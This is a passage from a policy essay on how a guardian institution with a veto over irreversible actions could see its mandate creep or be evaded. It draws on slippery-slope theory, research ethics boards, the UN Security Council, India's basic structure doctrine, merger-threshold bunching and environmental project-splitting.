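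Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this process "sorites with precedent". They place cases on a scale from zero, where leaving something alone is most clearly right, to one, where acting is most clearly right. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court acts in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it is similar, then in one at 0.85, and eventually in one at 0.1, where it plainly shouldn't. Decision-makers can easily miss this drift, because comparing a new case with the law's original purpose takes more work than comparing it with the latest ruling.

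The guardian could slide in the same way. Suppose it starts with the probes, at a restoration probability of about 0.01, and ignores any gap smaller than 0.10. It could reach the wetland, at 0.85, in nine further vetoes, which would take 180 years at five hearings a century. But the proposals would have to arrive in the right order. If they are evenly spread and arrive at random, only one in ten falls within 0.10 above the latest veto, and it moves the edge of what the guardian vetoes by 0.05 on average. Each hearing therefore advances the edge by an average of 0.005, and the wetland comes within reach after roughly 150 hearings, or three thousand years.

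The slide is much faster if the guardian ignores larger gaps. If it ignores gaps of up to 0.20, twice as many proposals extend its reach and each extends it twice as far, so the slide takes only about seven hundred years. Poor forecasts can lead it to ignore larger gaps, since a guardian that can't tell 0.30 from 0.50 has little reason to treat them differently.

This calculation assumes that only vetoes count as precedents. Rizzo and Whitman point out that the direction of the slide depends on where it starts. A guardian that began by permitting the drainage could move down the scale in equally small steps until it permitted the probes. If vetoes and permissions had equal weight, they would spread towards each other and meet somewhere in the middle, and the trigger would stay there. The mandate keeps growing only if the guardian extends its vetoes more readily than its permissions.

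### Blame and the cost of enforcement

The guardian would most likely stretch the trigger to avoid blame. If it allows an action that ends in disaster, everyone knows who allowed it, but nobody sees the benefit lost when it blocks an action that would have gone well. Critics of drug regulators have long made a similar complaint. Journalists can interview the victims of a harmful drug, but people who die waiting for a useful one seldom know that it would have saved them.

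In the earlier example, blocking an action cost 60 units and a permanent mistake cost 100, so the best line was a restoration probability of 0.40. Suppose the guardian takes full blame for permanent mistakes but hears about only a fifth of the cost of blocking. It will act as if blocking cost 12 units, prefer a line at 0.88, and want to block even the wetland drainage. Allowing the drainage has an expected loss of 15 units, so blocking it would cost 45 units more than allowing it.

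Fear of blame can also discourage a veto. A consortium that has spent thirty years designing probes will complain if the guardian blocks the project, whereas the people the probes would harm may not have been born yet. After the worst disasters, there may be no survivors to blame the guardian. The pressure to block is probably strongest for visible harms of moderate size, such as a ruined wetland, which are furthest from the guardian's original purpose.

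Enforcing the veto creates a separate pressure to stretch the trigger. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes one way a gun register could lead to confiscation. Police can use the register to find which houses to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper and more people may support it. Similarly, the guardian would need inspectors and surveillance to stop anyone launching probes. Once it had them, it could enforce a veto on a much smaller project at little extra cost.

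### Changing the description instead of the line

A numerical trigger makes it harder for the guardian to stretch the rule from case to case, but the guardian can still redescribe the action. Sunstein's highway example showed that any act is irreversible if described in enough detail. The wetland's 0.85 is the chance of getting back a working wetland with most of its former species. If the guardian instead required restoring the original soils, layer by layer, the chance might be 0.02. The drainage would then fall far below a line at 0.40, though the guardian had not moved the line or falsified a forecast.

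The guardian could also describe an action too broadly. A trial of the gene edit on fifty families might be fairly easy to contain, but the guardian could call it the first stage of a change to the whole population and assess it as proposal E.

A guardian can also extend its power if the threshold of evidence is vague. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) examines a well-known statement from a 1998 conference, which calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. On the weakest reading, the slightest sign of any harm is enough, so every risky activity qualifies. A stronger reading requires some preliminary evidence, but the statement doesn't specify how much. If the requirement is too strict, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. A guardian with a mandate over actions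 that "could plausibly" cause lock-in could choose whichever reading suited it.

### What a slippery slope needs

All of this shows that the mandate could grow, not that it would. Schauer, who defends rules as limits on power, is sceptical of most slippery-slope arguments. His main condition, as the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist summarises it, is that doing the right thing now must make it more likely that someone will do the wrong thing later. For example, the US government's power to tax incomes would in theory let it tax them at 100%, but this doesn't matter because the government has no incentive to do so. By this test, a critic of the guardian has to show that vetoing the probes would make a veto of the drainage more likely, not just that a row of small steps connects the two.

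Volokh defines slippery slopes more broadly, to include any case where a decision someone likes makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision that person opposes. He thinks they are unlikely if voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it. Under those conditions, a policy that is unpopular today would stay unpopular whatever people enacted first.

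Real observers have limited time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an extract from Volokh's article, explains that when a ruling under a vague legal rule is close enough to earlier ones, other judges and the press tend to let it pass and save their scepticism for rulings that stand out. The law can therefore move from A to D through B and C, even if nobody would have gone directly from A to D. This is less likely to happen to the guardian, because a hearing held once in twenty years would attract enormous attention. But few people at one hearing would remember the one held three hearings earlier.

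Middle positions can also be too much trouble to maintain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of American obscenity law, where the Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the exception for obscene speech, partly because the test was hard to apply. A guardian that had to estimate a restoration probability for every gene edit might block them all because that would be simpler.

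Rizzo and Whitman list four conditions that make a slide more likely: decision-makers disagree about the theory behind the rules, the theory is vague, people lack the knowledge to apply it, and the framework for developing new theories is loose. A reflection period would probably meet all four, since its purpose is to let people disagree about values and develop new ideas about them. Defining the trigger as a restoration probability makes the theory less vague, but nobody would know how to estimate that probability reliably for a new kind of action.

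LaFollette warns in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery-slope arguments persuade people even when the details are vague or missing, and that a better argument is usually available. The better argument against vetoing the drainage is that the veto gives up 60 units to avoid an expected loss of 15. A critic needs the slippery-slope argument only to object to an earlier veto that was justified in itself.

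### A reflection period that nobody can end

In the worst case, the guardian's power would never end. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that after centuries without major change, people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto that decision, and the reflection might continue for ever.

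Suppose twenty blocs of countries must all agree to end the period, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty agree is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If they vote every fifty years and the votes are independent, the chance that at least one vote succeeds within a thousand years is about 92%. But if one bloc benefits from the period and always refuses, the chance is zero. Hanson's point about attitudes makes permanent refusal the more realistic case, because the period itself would create people who wanted to keep it.

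The guardian's charter covers irreversible actions, and a vote to change the rules is not obviously one of them, so the guardian would not automatically have a veto over ending the period. But ending the period would allow every irreversible action the guardian had blocked, so the guardian could call the vote the most irreversible action of all. Like proposal C, the charter might also fail its own test if a few supporters could prevent its repeal.

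Stocker has a similar worry, for different reasons. He asks, if humanity could run a collective philosophy project for ten thousand years, "why would we ever want to stop?" He also doubts that the project has a natural end because, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks some good ways of life may be incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were. A charter that kept the guardian in place until humanity agreed on its values might then keep it for ever. Stocker also suspects that the people doing the reflecting might defend their own society as blindly as Aristotle defended slavery.

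Defenders of the reflection period can reply that a permanent reflection would be bad, but perhaps not as bad as extinction or permanent tyranny, and that it would leave people alive who might yet change their minds. They can also say that a static society may be less strange than Hanson suggests, since most of human history was static by modern standards. These replies address whether the risk is worth taking but don't reduce it.

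A stronger reply is that the guardian should block only changes that people could never reverse even in principle, and leave alone the broad social changes Hanson has in mind. People would then have less chance to get used to a frozen world. But a world constitution is reversible in principle, so the guardian could do little about one, even if it was permanent in practice. Something would also have to keep the narrower mandate from expanding.

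### Research ethics boards

Real institutions with vague triggers offer some evidence about whether such mandates grow. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on human subjects before it begins. The federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which could cover both a drug trial and a historian's interviews.

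According to the Illinois News Bureau, the rules originally applied only to medical institutions with federal grants for research on human subjects. Universities gradually extended them to privately funded work, and researchers sometimes had to submit large amounts of paperwork for routine surveys and interviews. *Regulating Creativity* (2007) describes how the boards spread from medicine to a wide range of social science and some of the humanities.

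A committee chaired by C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, called this growth "mission creep" in a report known as the Illinois White Paper. The American Historical Association (2006) agreed, complaining that boards often rejected low-risk proposals unnecessarily and had less time for the risky research that needed oversight. *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* reports that the committee wanted some activities, such as journalism and oral history, removed from review altogether. Five years later, Gunsalus thought the discussion had moved forward but solutions were still hard to find.

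Fear of blame seems to explain more of this growth than precedent does. The Illinois News Bureau attributes it to universities trying to avoid scandals and lawsuits. A university might be sued for approving a harmful study, but would rarely be sued over a harmless study that never happened.

There is also a respectable case for wide review. *Mission Creep* (2006), a post on a blog about protecting research subjects, objects that the White Paper treats risk as the only reason for boards. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the American rules, also requires justice and respect for persons. A harmless survey can still deceive people or recruit them unfairly, so the post concludes that all research needs some independent review. On this view, the boards expanded to do what they were meant to do. A guardian could defend its expansion in the same way if its charter stated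 several broad purposes.

### The Security Council and "threat to the peace"

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter doesn't define these terms, and the Council decides for itself whether they apply.

The UN's founders were thinking mainly of wars between states. In 1966 the Security Council found a threat to the peace in Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. In 1992 it decided that the scale of the human tragedy in Somalia was a threat in itself, and in 1994 it authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president. After the attacks of September 2001 it treated any act of international terrorism as a threat and required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2014 it described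 the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, though it imposed no sanctions.

The Council tried to prevent some of these decisions from becoming precedents. Its resolutions on Somalia and Haiti both stressed the "unique character" of the situation. Rizzo and Whitman recognise the same strategy in courts that label a decision a mere exception. This wording didn't stop the Council from finding new kinds of threat.

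Supporters see these decisions as adapting to a world where most wars are civil wars, and where refugees and armed groups cross borders. A Council that could act only on invasions would have been irrelevant to many of the worst conflicts since 1990. The timing is also evidence against a simple slippery slope, because much of the growth came when the Cold War ended and the permanent members stopped blocking each other so often. They may have been using a power that the wording had always given them.

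The Security Council's role has not expanded automatically either. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a factor in the Council's work on security. Any of the five permanent members can veto an expansion, but a guardian made up of a single body would not have this internal check.

### India's basic structure doctrine

The Indian Supreme Court is a closer parallel to the guardian, because it can block permanent changes to a constitution. Article 368 lets Parliament amend the constitution, and its original text listed no subjects as off limits. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Court held seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not alter its "basic structure". The majority judges gave different examples of what this structure included.

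The list has since grown. The Court added free and fair elections in 1975. In 1980 it added the limits on Parliament's amending power, so that Parliament could not abolish the doctrine by amendment. In 1994 it relied on secularism, as part of the basic structure, in a case about an executive act, the dismissal of state governments, rather than an amendment. In 2015 it struck down an amendment that would have let a new commission, which included the law minister, select senior judges. The Court held that the change threatened judicial independence. It was ruling on who could choose its own members, and it kept the existing system, in which senior judges have the main say.

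The case for the doctrine is strong. The 1975 ruling came during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had jailed its opponents and passed an amendment to stop the courts from reviewing her own disputed election. Another amendment in 1976 declared Parliament's amending power unlimited. Without the doctrine, a temporary majority might have made itself permanent, the kind of lock-in the guardian is supposed to prevent.

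The Court has also struck down only a handful of more than a hundred amendments. In 2022 it upheld a quota for poorer citizens outside the groups that already had one, by three votes to two. The number of grounds for a veto can therefore grow much faster than the number of vetoes. But even an unused ground has some effect, because Parliament may drop an amendment it expects the Court to reject.

### Mandates that shrank, and a rule that grew

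Some vague mandates have become narrower. In 2017 the US government revised the rules for research ethics boards and removed oral history, journalism and biography from the definition of research. That was roughly what Gunsalus's committee had wanted more than a decade earlier.

The Clean Water Act of 1972 is another example. It protects "the waters of the United States", a phrase that federal agencies gradually extended from rivers to wetlands and even to isolated ponds that migratory birds used. The Supreme Court ruled out the ponds in 2001. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), it limited the Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent waters. Four justices objected that this test excluded wetlands separated from a river only by a bank or a levee.

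A precise rule can also come to cover more cases without a change in its wording. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals and left officials very little discretion. Over the following decades, chemists learned to detect far smaller traces, so the clause covered substances that nobody had known were in food. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that regulators could not make an exception for pesticide residues with a negligible risk, and in 1996 Congress removed such residues from the clause. Similarly, if ecologists discovered that damage they had thought temporary was permanent, a guardian using a trigger based on restoration probability would block more actions without reinterpreting the trigger.

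These histories can't show how often vague mandates grow. The boards, the Council and the Indian Court are well known partly because their powers grew, and few people write about an agency that stays within its limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 bodies with vague mandates expand, and 20 of 100 with precise mandates do. Someone who studied only the five most famous expansions might conclude that vague mandates always grow, when the true figure is 30% and vagueness accounts for at most ten percentage points of it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to list such bodies when they were founded and follow all of them.

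The examples are better evidence of how mandates expand than of how often they do. In the two cases where a mandate shrank, the change came from outside the body that held it. Two hand-picked cases don't prove that outsiders are necessary, but they suggest looking for a safeguard outside the guardian.

### Who decides what the guardian may decide

The most direct safeguard is a separate body that rules on whether a proposal falls within the guardian's mandate, not on the proposal's merits. If its members had no responsibility for disasters, they would be under less pressure to read the trigger broadly. They would also have to be appointed and funded independently of the guardian.

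The outside body could also make mistakes, and some would be worse than the guardian's. If it wrongly decided that the probes were outside the mandate, nobody could recall them. It could also expand its own power by judging the merits of each project while claiming to decide only jurisdiction. A third body to supervise the second would raise the same problem. The charter can reduce the danger by delaying any irreversible action until a jurisdictional dispute is settled, although opponents could then raise disputes to stall projects.

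### Putting the burden of proof on the guardian

The charter should also specify who has the burden of proof. It could require the guardian to prove that an action falls below the line. Many supporters of the precautionary principle would instead make whoever proposes an activity prove that it is safe. Turner and Hartzell note that the 1998 statement doesn't include this requirement, since it calls for precautions without specifying who must take them or pay for them.

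The charter might require an estimate at least one standard error below the line for a veto. With a line at 0.40 and a standard error of 0.10, the guardian could then veto an action only if it estimated the restoration probability at 0.30 or less. An action with a true probability of 0.50 would have about a 2% chance of a mistaken veto, compared with 16% before. But the guardian would allow some actions it should have blocked. On the earlier figures, this adds 0.5 units of loss per case.

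The burden is hardest to meet when little is known about an action. For an action that nobody has tried, the standard error might be 0.25, and the guardian would need an estimate of 0.15 or less. The world constitution, with an estimate of 0.28, would then go ahead. The added loss would be about 3 units per case, mostly from new kinds of action, the main reason for having a guardian.

Rizzo and Whitman see another advantage in presumptions. A fixed line looks arbitrary, so people press to move it, and a line at 0.40 could move to 0.41 by the same reasoning that leads from one case to the next. A presumption relieves some of that pressure by treating the line as somewhat arbitrary and allowing exceptions on strong evidence. But if each exception becomes a precedent, the gradual shift starts again. The charter could include a declaration that exceptions are not binding in later cases, though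 the Security Council's experience suggests that such declarations may not achieve much.

### Vetoes that lapse

A veto that lapses unless the guardian renews it changes who benefits from deadlock. The Security Council set no end date when it imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and the main trade sanctions lasted until 2003. This is Hanson's argument on a small scale. The Council later began to put time limits on some sanctions, such as the one-year arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, so that a country that wants the sanctions to continue has to win a vote.

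The reflection period and the guardian's charter could also lapse unless renewed. A small group could then no longer prolong them by refusing to end them. But if renewal required unanimity, a small group, such as one with probes ready to launch, could end them by refusing to renew. Requiring a simple majority either to renew or to end them would give neither group a veto, but would leave the period dependent on ordinary politics.

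Lapsing is also risky for individual vetoes because a single failed renewal ends the veto. Suppose a veto on the probes should last a century, and each renewal has a 99% chance of passing. The veto has about a 90% chance of lasting the century if it is renewed every ten years, but only a 37% chance if it is renewed every year. Frequent renewal is therefore better suited to actions near the line, where a mistaken veto is more likely. Even for those actions, renewal may become a formality, especially if the guardian conducts the review itself.

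### Published reasons and fixed descriptions

Published reasons would let outsiders check whether the guardian had followed the charter, but the guardian could also reuse them to expand the trigger in later cases. The charter could require each ruling to compare the proposal with the original trigger and state how much it differs from the first proposal vetoed. Observers would then see the total effect of a series of small steps, which they would miss if they compared each ruling only with the previous one. Under this rule, the guardian could not use its earlier rulings alone to justify a veto.

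Published reasons are of little use if the guardian can choose how to describe the action. The charter should therefore fix the descriptions of as many kinds of action as the drafter can foresee. An independent panel could describe new kinds of action before anyone estimates their restoration probability, so that its members couldn't choose a description to get a particular result.

Fixed descriptions can become outdated, and the panel would have the most discretion over technologies nobody had foreseen. The charter could allow revisions that apply only to future proposals. It could also require a supermajority to change the caps or the line, although this would make the drafter's mistakes as hard to change as the limits on the guardian.

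Reliable limits could make people more willing to create a guardian. Volokh observes that fear of a slippery slope can stop people from adopting a policy they would otherwise support, and that a constitutional right can reassure them by ruling out the more extreme policy they fear. Someone who would accept a veto on self-replicating probes but not on farming has reason to support the guardian only if its limits seem likely to hold.

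## Checking how others could get under the line

When the guardian's limits are fixed and public, people with projects can see exactly what they have to get past. Some will turn to evasion, arranging or describing an action so that it avoids triggering the veto but has the same effect. For example, a consortium is evading the veto if it fits its probes with a recall device it expects to fail, only to improve the forecast. Fitting a working device is not evasion, because it makes the probes easier to undo.

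### Four methods

Sponsors can adjust an action until it just passes. For example, the states behind proposal C, the world constitution, might loosen its amendment rule until the restoration probability rises from 0.28 to 0.40, the line in the worked example. A real increase does little harm, because blocking and allowing have the same expected loss at the line. But if the looser rule does not make repeal easier in practice, the true probability is still 0.28, and the guardian allows an action with an expected loss of 72 units, compared with 60 for a veto.

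Sponsors can also split an action into parts that each pass, or act before the guardian can rule. If they launch the probes before a ruling, for example, they don't have to argue about the probability of restoration.

They can also leave the action unchanged and influence the estimate instead. Suppose forecasts have a standard error of 0.10, as before, and the convention behind the constitution commissions its own. A single honest forecast has about a 12% chance of coming out at 0.40 or higher. If the convention commissions five independent, honest forecasts and submits only the highest, the chance of passing is 46%, and with ten it is 71%.

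Putting the burden of proof on the guardian makes this worse, because the burden is harder to meet when forecasts are uncertain. Sponsors would gain by withholding any study that might narrow the range of forecasts.

### One constitution in four amendments

Suppose the convention passes its constitution as four amendments to existing treaties, each with a restoration probability of 0.73. Each amendment looks easily reversible on its own, so the guardian has to let it through. But people who want the old arrangements back must undo all four. If the chances are independent, the probability of doing so is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.28, the same as for the constitution passed in one piece. Two amendments at 0.53 each would be enough to clear a line at 0.40, and the four at 0.73 would clear a line at 0.70.

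If sponsors split an action with restoration probability *R* into *n* equal and independent parts, each part has a restoration probability of *R* to the power of 1/*n*. This approaches 1 as *n* grows, so with enough parts, each will pass any line below 1. For example, an action at 0.01 would pass a line at 0.40 if it were split into six parts. Splitting works when the permanence comes from the parts' combined effect. Launching proposal A's probes one at a time doesn't help, because even a single probe can't be recalled.

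The four chances may not be independent. If one change of political mood would lead to the repeal of all four amendments, the chance of undoing them all is close to 0.73, and the split has hidden very little. If the first amendment makes the other three harder to repeal, that chance could be well below 0.28. The guardian therefore needs a forecast of the chance of undoing all four together, because multiplying the separate figures could give a result that is too low or too high.

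Multiplication also fails when splitting a scheme keeps each part under a cap. A drainage scheme four times the size of proposal D would cost about 8% of a year's world output to reverse, so it would have almost no chance of restoration under the 3% cap. If it were split into four schemes at 2% each, each would score 0.85, and even the product of those scores, 0.52, is above the line. The guardian therefore has to apply the cap to the combined cost of reversing all four.

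The choice of earlier state matters too. If the guardian measures restoration from the day before each amendment, it will count the third amendment as undone once the world is back to having only the first two. It would have to measure all four from the day before the first instead.

### Mergers too small to report

Company mergers are a close precedent, because they are hard to undo and the duty to report them depends on their size. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and that the US government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. Firms learned to complete doubtful deals quickly and quietly, a practice known as midnight mergers. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 stopped most of this by making firms notify the Federal Trade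 Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in advance, then wait up to thirty days.

Companies don't have to notify the agencies of small deals, but the agencies can still challenge those deals under competition law. In 2001 Congress raised the main notification threshold to $50 million, from between $10 million and $15 million. Reported deals fell by about 52% that fiscal year, to 2,376, according to FTC and DOJ (2002).

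Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. It covered more than 57,000 mergers over eighteen years, comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones that firms still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals but not among the larger ones, and Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to firms responding to the lighter scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the resulting consolidation at more than $50 billion of US output in ten years.

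Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but not that the extra mergers did harm. Wollmann's study counted two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, which is far broader than a real market. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases from the 1970s, the four-digit industry was at least a hundred times larger than the market the cartel had apparently covered. Some firms may also have merged simply because merging had become cheaper. Wollmann says that his results don't settle where the threshold should be.

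*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020), a later study of kidney dialysis clinics, answers part of this criticism. Patients need treatment about three times a week and can't travel far, so it is fairly clear which clinics compete. The study covers more than 4,000 attempted purchases over two decades, about half of them exempt. The FTC blocked more than 80% of the reportable purchases that would have created a local monopoly, but less than 2% of the exempt ones. After exempt purchases of close competitors, hospitalisation rates rose by 3.1 percentage points and survival rates fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points, compared with other purchases.

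The FTC had the power to stop the exempt purchases but usually didn't learn of them in time. A guardian could be just as helpless if sponsors had to notify it only when they judged a project to be below the line. The convention could privately decide that its constitution was at 0.45 and never apply. The duty to notify therefore has to cover more projects than the veto, and it shouldn't depend on the sponsor's own estimate.

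Most of these firms were using an exemption that Congress had given them, not evading the rule. A size threshold is also a poor proxy for harm. Wollmann imagines a country with two hospitals in every city, each worth $80 million, and a reporting threshold of $90 million. One hospital in each city could buy the other, and every city would have a hospital monopoly without any merger being reported. Restoration probability is closer to the purpose of the veto than price is to the purpose of merger review, so a trigger based on it should let through fewer harmful actions that nobody has disguised.

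### Deals priced just below the threshold

Economists call it bunching when people adjust their behaviour to gather just on the better side of a line. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on two kinds of threshold that give people a reason to do this. At a kink, the reward for going further changes, as when the tax on each extra pound of income goes up. At a notch, the total reward changes at once, and a veto is a very large notch. The World Bank mentions firms that report earnings just below the level where a costly regulation begins, and people who work just under the hours that count as full-time.

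Not everyone responds to a notch. In Pakistan, crossing certain income thresholds once raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found many taxpayers just below those thresholds, but others stayed just above, even though earning slightly less would have left them with more after tax. Sponsors of civilizational projects would probably be more likely to respond, because they would have far better advice than most taxpayers and far more at stake.

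Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the merger threshold. They sorted 19,886 American deals from 2001 to early 2020 into bands $2.5 million wide. The band immediately below the threshold contained 176 deals, compared with 121 expected from the neighbouring bands, and the band immediately above contained 96, compared with 141 expected. They repeated the test at fifty made-up thresholds, and only one produced a stronger break than the real one. They found no such break in industries that never have to report, such as hotels.

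The contracts suggest how firms kept prices down. Deals just below the threshold more often included an earnout, which is a later payment that depends on how the business performs. Earnouts leave the parties some discretion over the stated price. Buyers of private companies paid smaller premiums in these deals and were more likely to employ the seller's chief executive afterwards. Industry profit margins rose by 1.1 percentage points more when competitors merged just below the threshold than when they merged just above it.

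The effect on enforcement was probably small. The 55 extra deals equal about 6% of the in-depth reviews the agencies opened in those years, but the agencies would not have investigated most of these deals even if the firms had reported them. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4% of the deals up to $50 million above the threshold. At that rate, they would have investigated about five of the 55.

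Wollmann found no bunching among dialysis firms. Fines for deliberate avoidance can exceed $42,000 a day, which may have deterred them. They also had little need to shrink their deals, since a typical clinic sold for $3.5 million to $5.5 million and a chain could buy several without coming near the threshold. Wollmann did find about twenty sales of a single clinic by one large chain to another that raised local concentration by unusually large amounts. These sales are consistent with chains splitting larger deals to stay under the threshold, but so few cases can't prove it.

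Studies of bunching probably miss a good deal of avoidance, because they can only use mergers whose price is known. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann finds that firms did not publish the price in about 60% of more than 123,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. After the threshold rose in 2001, mergers with unpublished prices became nearly 50% more common relative to those with published prices. He infers that some firms withheld the price so that the agencies wouldn't notice the merger.

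Harm can also occur without manipulation. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) studied exempt purchases of publicly listed companies, whose size is hard to manipulate. Research spending and competition still fell after these purchases, compared with mergers that firms had to report. Preventing evasion would therefore not fix a badly placed threshold.

Kepler and colleagues needed almost 20,000 deals to detect an excess of 55. With five hearings a century, nobody could find bunching at the guardian's line by counting cases, so the guardian would have to check each proposal separately for trimming.

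### Splitting in environmental law

Environmental regulators have long dealt with developers, and sometimes agencies, that divide a large project into small ones. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required an environmental assessment only for projects above a certain size. Nobody had ever assessed a peat extraction project under these rules, although machines had made small-scale digging much more intensive and valuable bogs were disappearing. The Court ruled that Ireland had to consider the cumulative effect of projects, because otherwise developers could get around the law by splitting them. In the same way, the draining of a wetland like the one in proposal D could get past the guardian as a series of small schemes.

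American courts have tried to define when several projects count as one. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it would serve. A federal appeals court required a joint assessment because the sales could not go ahead without the road and nobody would have built the road without the sales. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the energy regulator had separately assessed one of four upgrades to the same stretch of gas pipeline. Another appeals court held that the four were physically and financially connected, so the regulator had to consider them together.

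Courts often ask whether each part has independent utility, meaning that it would be worth building without the others. Applied to the constitution, the test might separate an amendment creating a world court, which could be useful alone, from one that raises the majority needed for repeal. But the court also helps make the whole hard to undo, so sponsors could pass a permanent arrangement in parts that were each useful. The test could miss this because it is designed to detect artificial divisions, and parts can combine into something permanent without having been divided artificially.

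### Red lines and faits accomplis

International crises may be a better guide than mergers and building projects to how the guardian's applicants would behave, because they are rarer and involve more powerful actors. The political scientist Dan Altman, in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), argues that states often gain ground by working around each other's red lines instead of threatening war. They look for lines that are arbitrary, so that a small step over can seem too trivial to fight about, or incomplete, so that some route around is still open.

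In the Berlin blockade, each side chose a move that left the other to fire first. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which the Soviet Union could have stopped only by shooting at aircraft.

If a charter listed spacecraft, genomes and constitutions, sponsors could turn to a technology that wasn't on the list. A line at 0.40 covers every kind of action, but its exact position is arbitrary. A guardian may hesitate to stop a popular project at 0.39 over a difference of 0.01, and each concession would make the next one harder to refuse.

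Altman's work also suggests that acting first often works. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counts 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, against 13 occasions on which a public threat made a state hand territory over. A fait accompli works because the other side must choose between accepting it and starting a fight to reverse it. If the action were irreversible, the guardian could only accept it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court later sent him to prison, but the girls still have the edited genes.

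### Would a vague trigger do better?

With a vague trigger, sponsors have no exact figure to aim for. A convention that doesn't know whether the guardian will stop a change at 0.30 or 0.50 has some reason to leave a margin. Splitting a change is also less useful, because a guardian with a mandate over "practically irreversible" change could ask whether the four amendments were irreversible together.

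Someone can cross a vague line in small steps, as in the sorites paradox. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling imagines a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts to wade.

Standards also encourage a kind of strategic behavior that rules don't. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital, but only if they can do so cheaply. Only the bank itself knows its cost. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement first and must guess what banks can afford. Under a standard such as "due care", the banks first choose how much capital to hold, and the regulator sets the requirement after seeing their choices.

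The standard can do better than the rule when there are many small banks. No single bank can affect the requirement, so the banks' choices reveal how expensive capital is. In one numerical example, the best rule achieves a net gain of zero and the standard achieves 0.076.

A single large bank knows that its choice will influence the requirement. In that example, extra capital is worth 0.5 to society and costs a low-cost bank 0.1, so society gains 0.4 on net if the bank raises the capital at the start. But if changing course later would cost a further 0.45, the regulator would lose by insisting on a higher level once the bank has chosen a low one. The bank foresees this and chooses the low level. A rule avoids the problem because the regulator commits to it before the bank chooses.

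The guardian would have few applicants, all of them large, and they would know their own costs better than it did. Under a standard, the consortium behind the probes could leave out an expensive recall device, spend thirty years building, and then argue that a redesign would ruin it. A guardian that could consider hardship might give way. However, Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator enforces rules perfectly, which excludes trimming and splitting, so their model shows how people can exploit a standard but not whether they would exploit a rule less.

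Vagueness also favours bold sponsors over cautious ones. Suppose the guardian will draw the line at 0.40, but sponsors' guesses are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.60. One in four sponsors with a project at 0.50 will wrongly expect a veto and may give up. One in four with a project at 0.30 will wrongly expect permission and may start work. The self-serving bias that Korobkin describes would probably enlarge the second group.

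The drafter therefore has to choose between triggers that can be gamed in different ways. The ways around a fixed line are at least predictable, so the drafter can prepare for them, though each remedy has drawbacks.

### Adding related actions together

The direct answer to splitting is to add related actions together and judge the total. American merger law does this in places. For example, *16 CFR Part 801* generally requires a buyer to count together the assets it buys from the same seller within 180 days.

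If the guardian did the same with the four amendments, the combined figure would be 0.73 after the first, 0.53 after the second and 0.39 after the third, so the guardian would block the third. That stops the constitution, but the first two amendments stay in force, and the sponsors of the third lose a measure that might have been harmless alone. If different groups had sponsored the amendments, each would have had a reason to go first and use up the allowance, which is the sort of hurry a reflection period is supposed to discourage.

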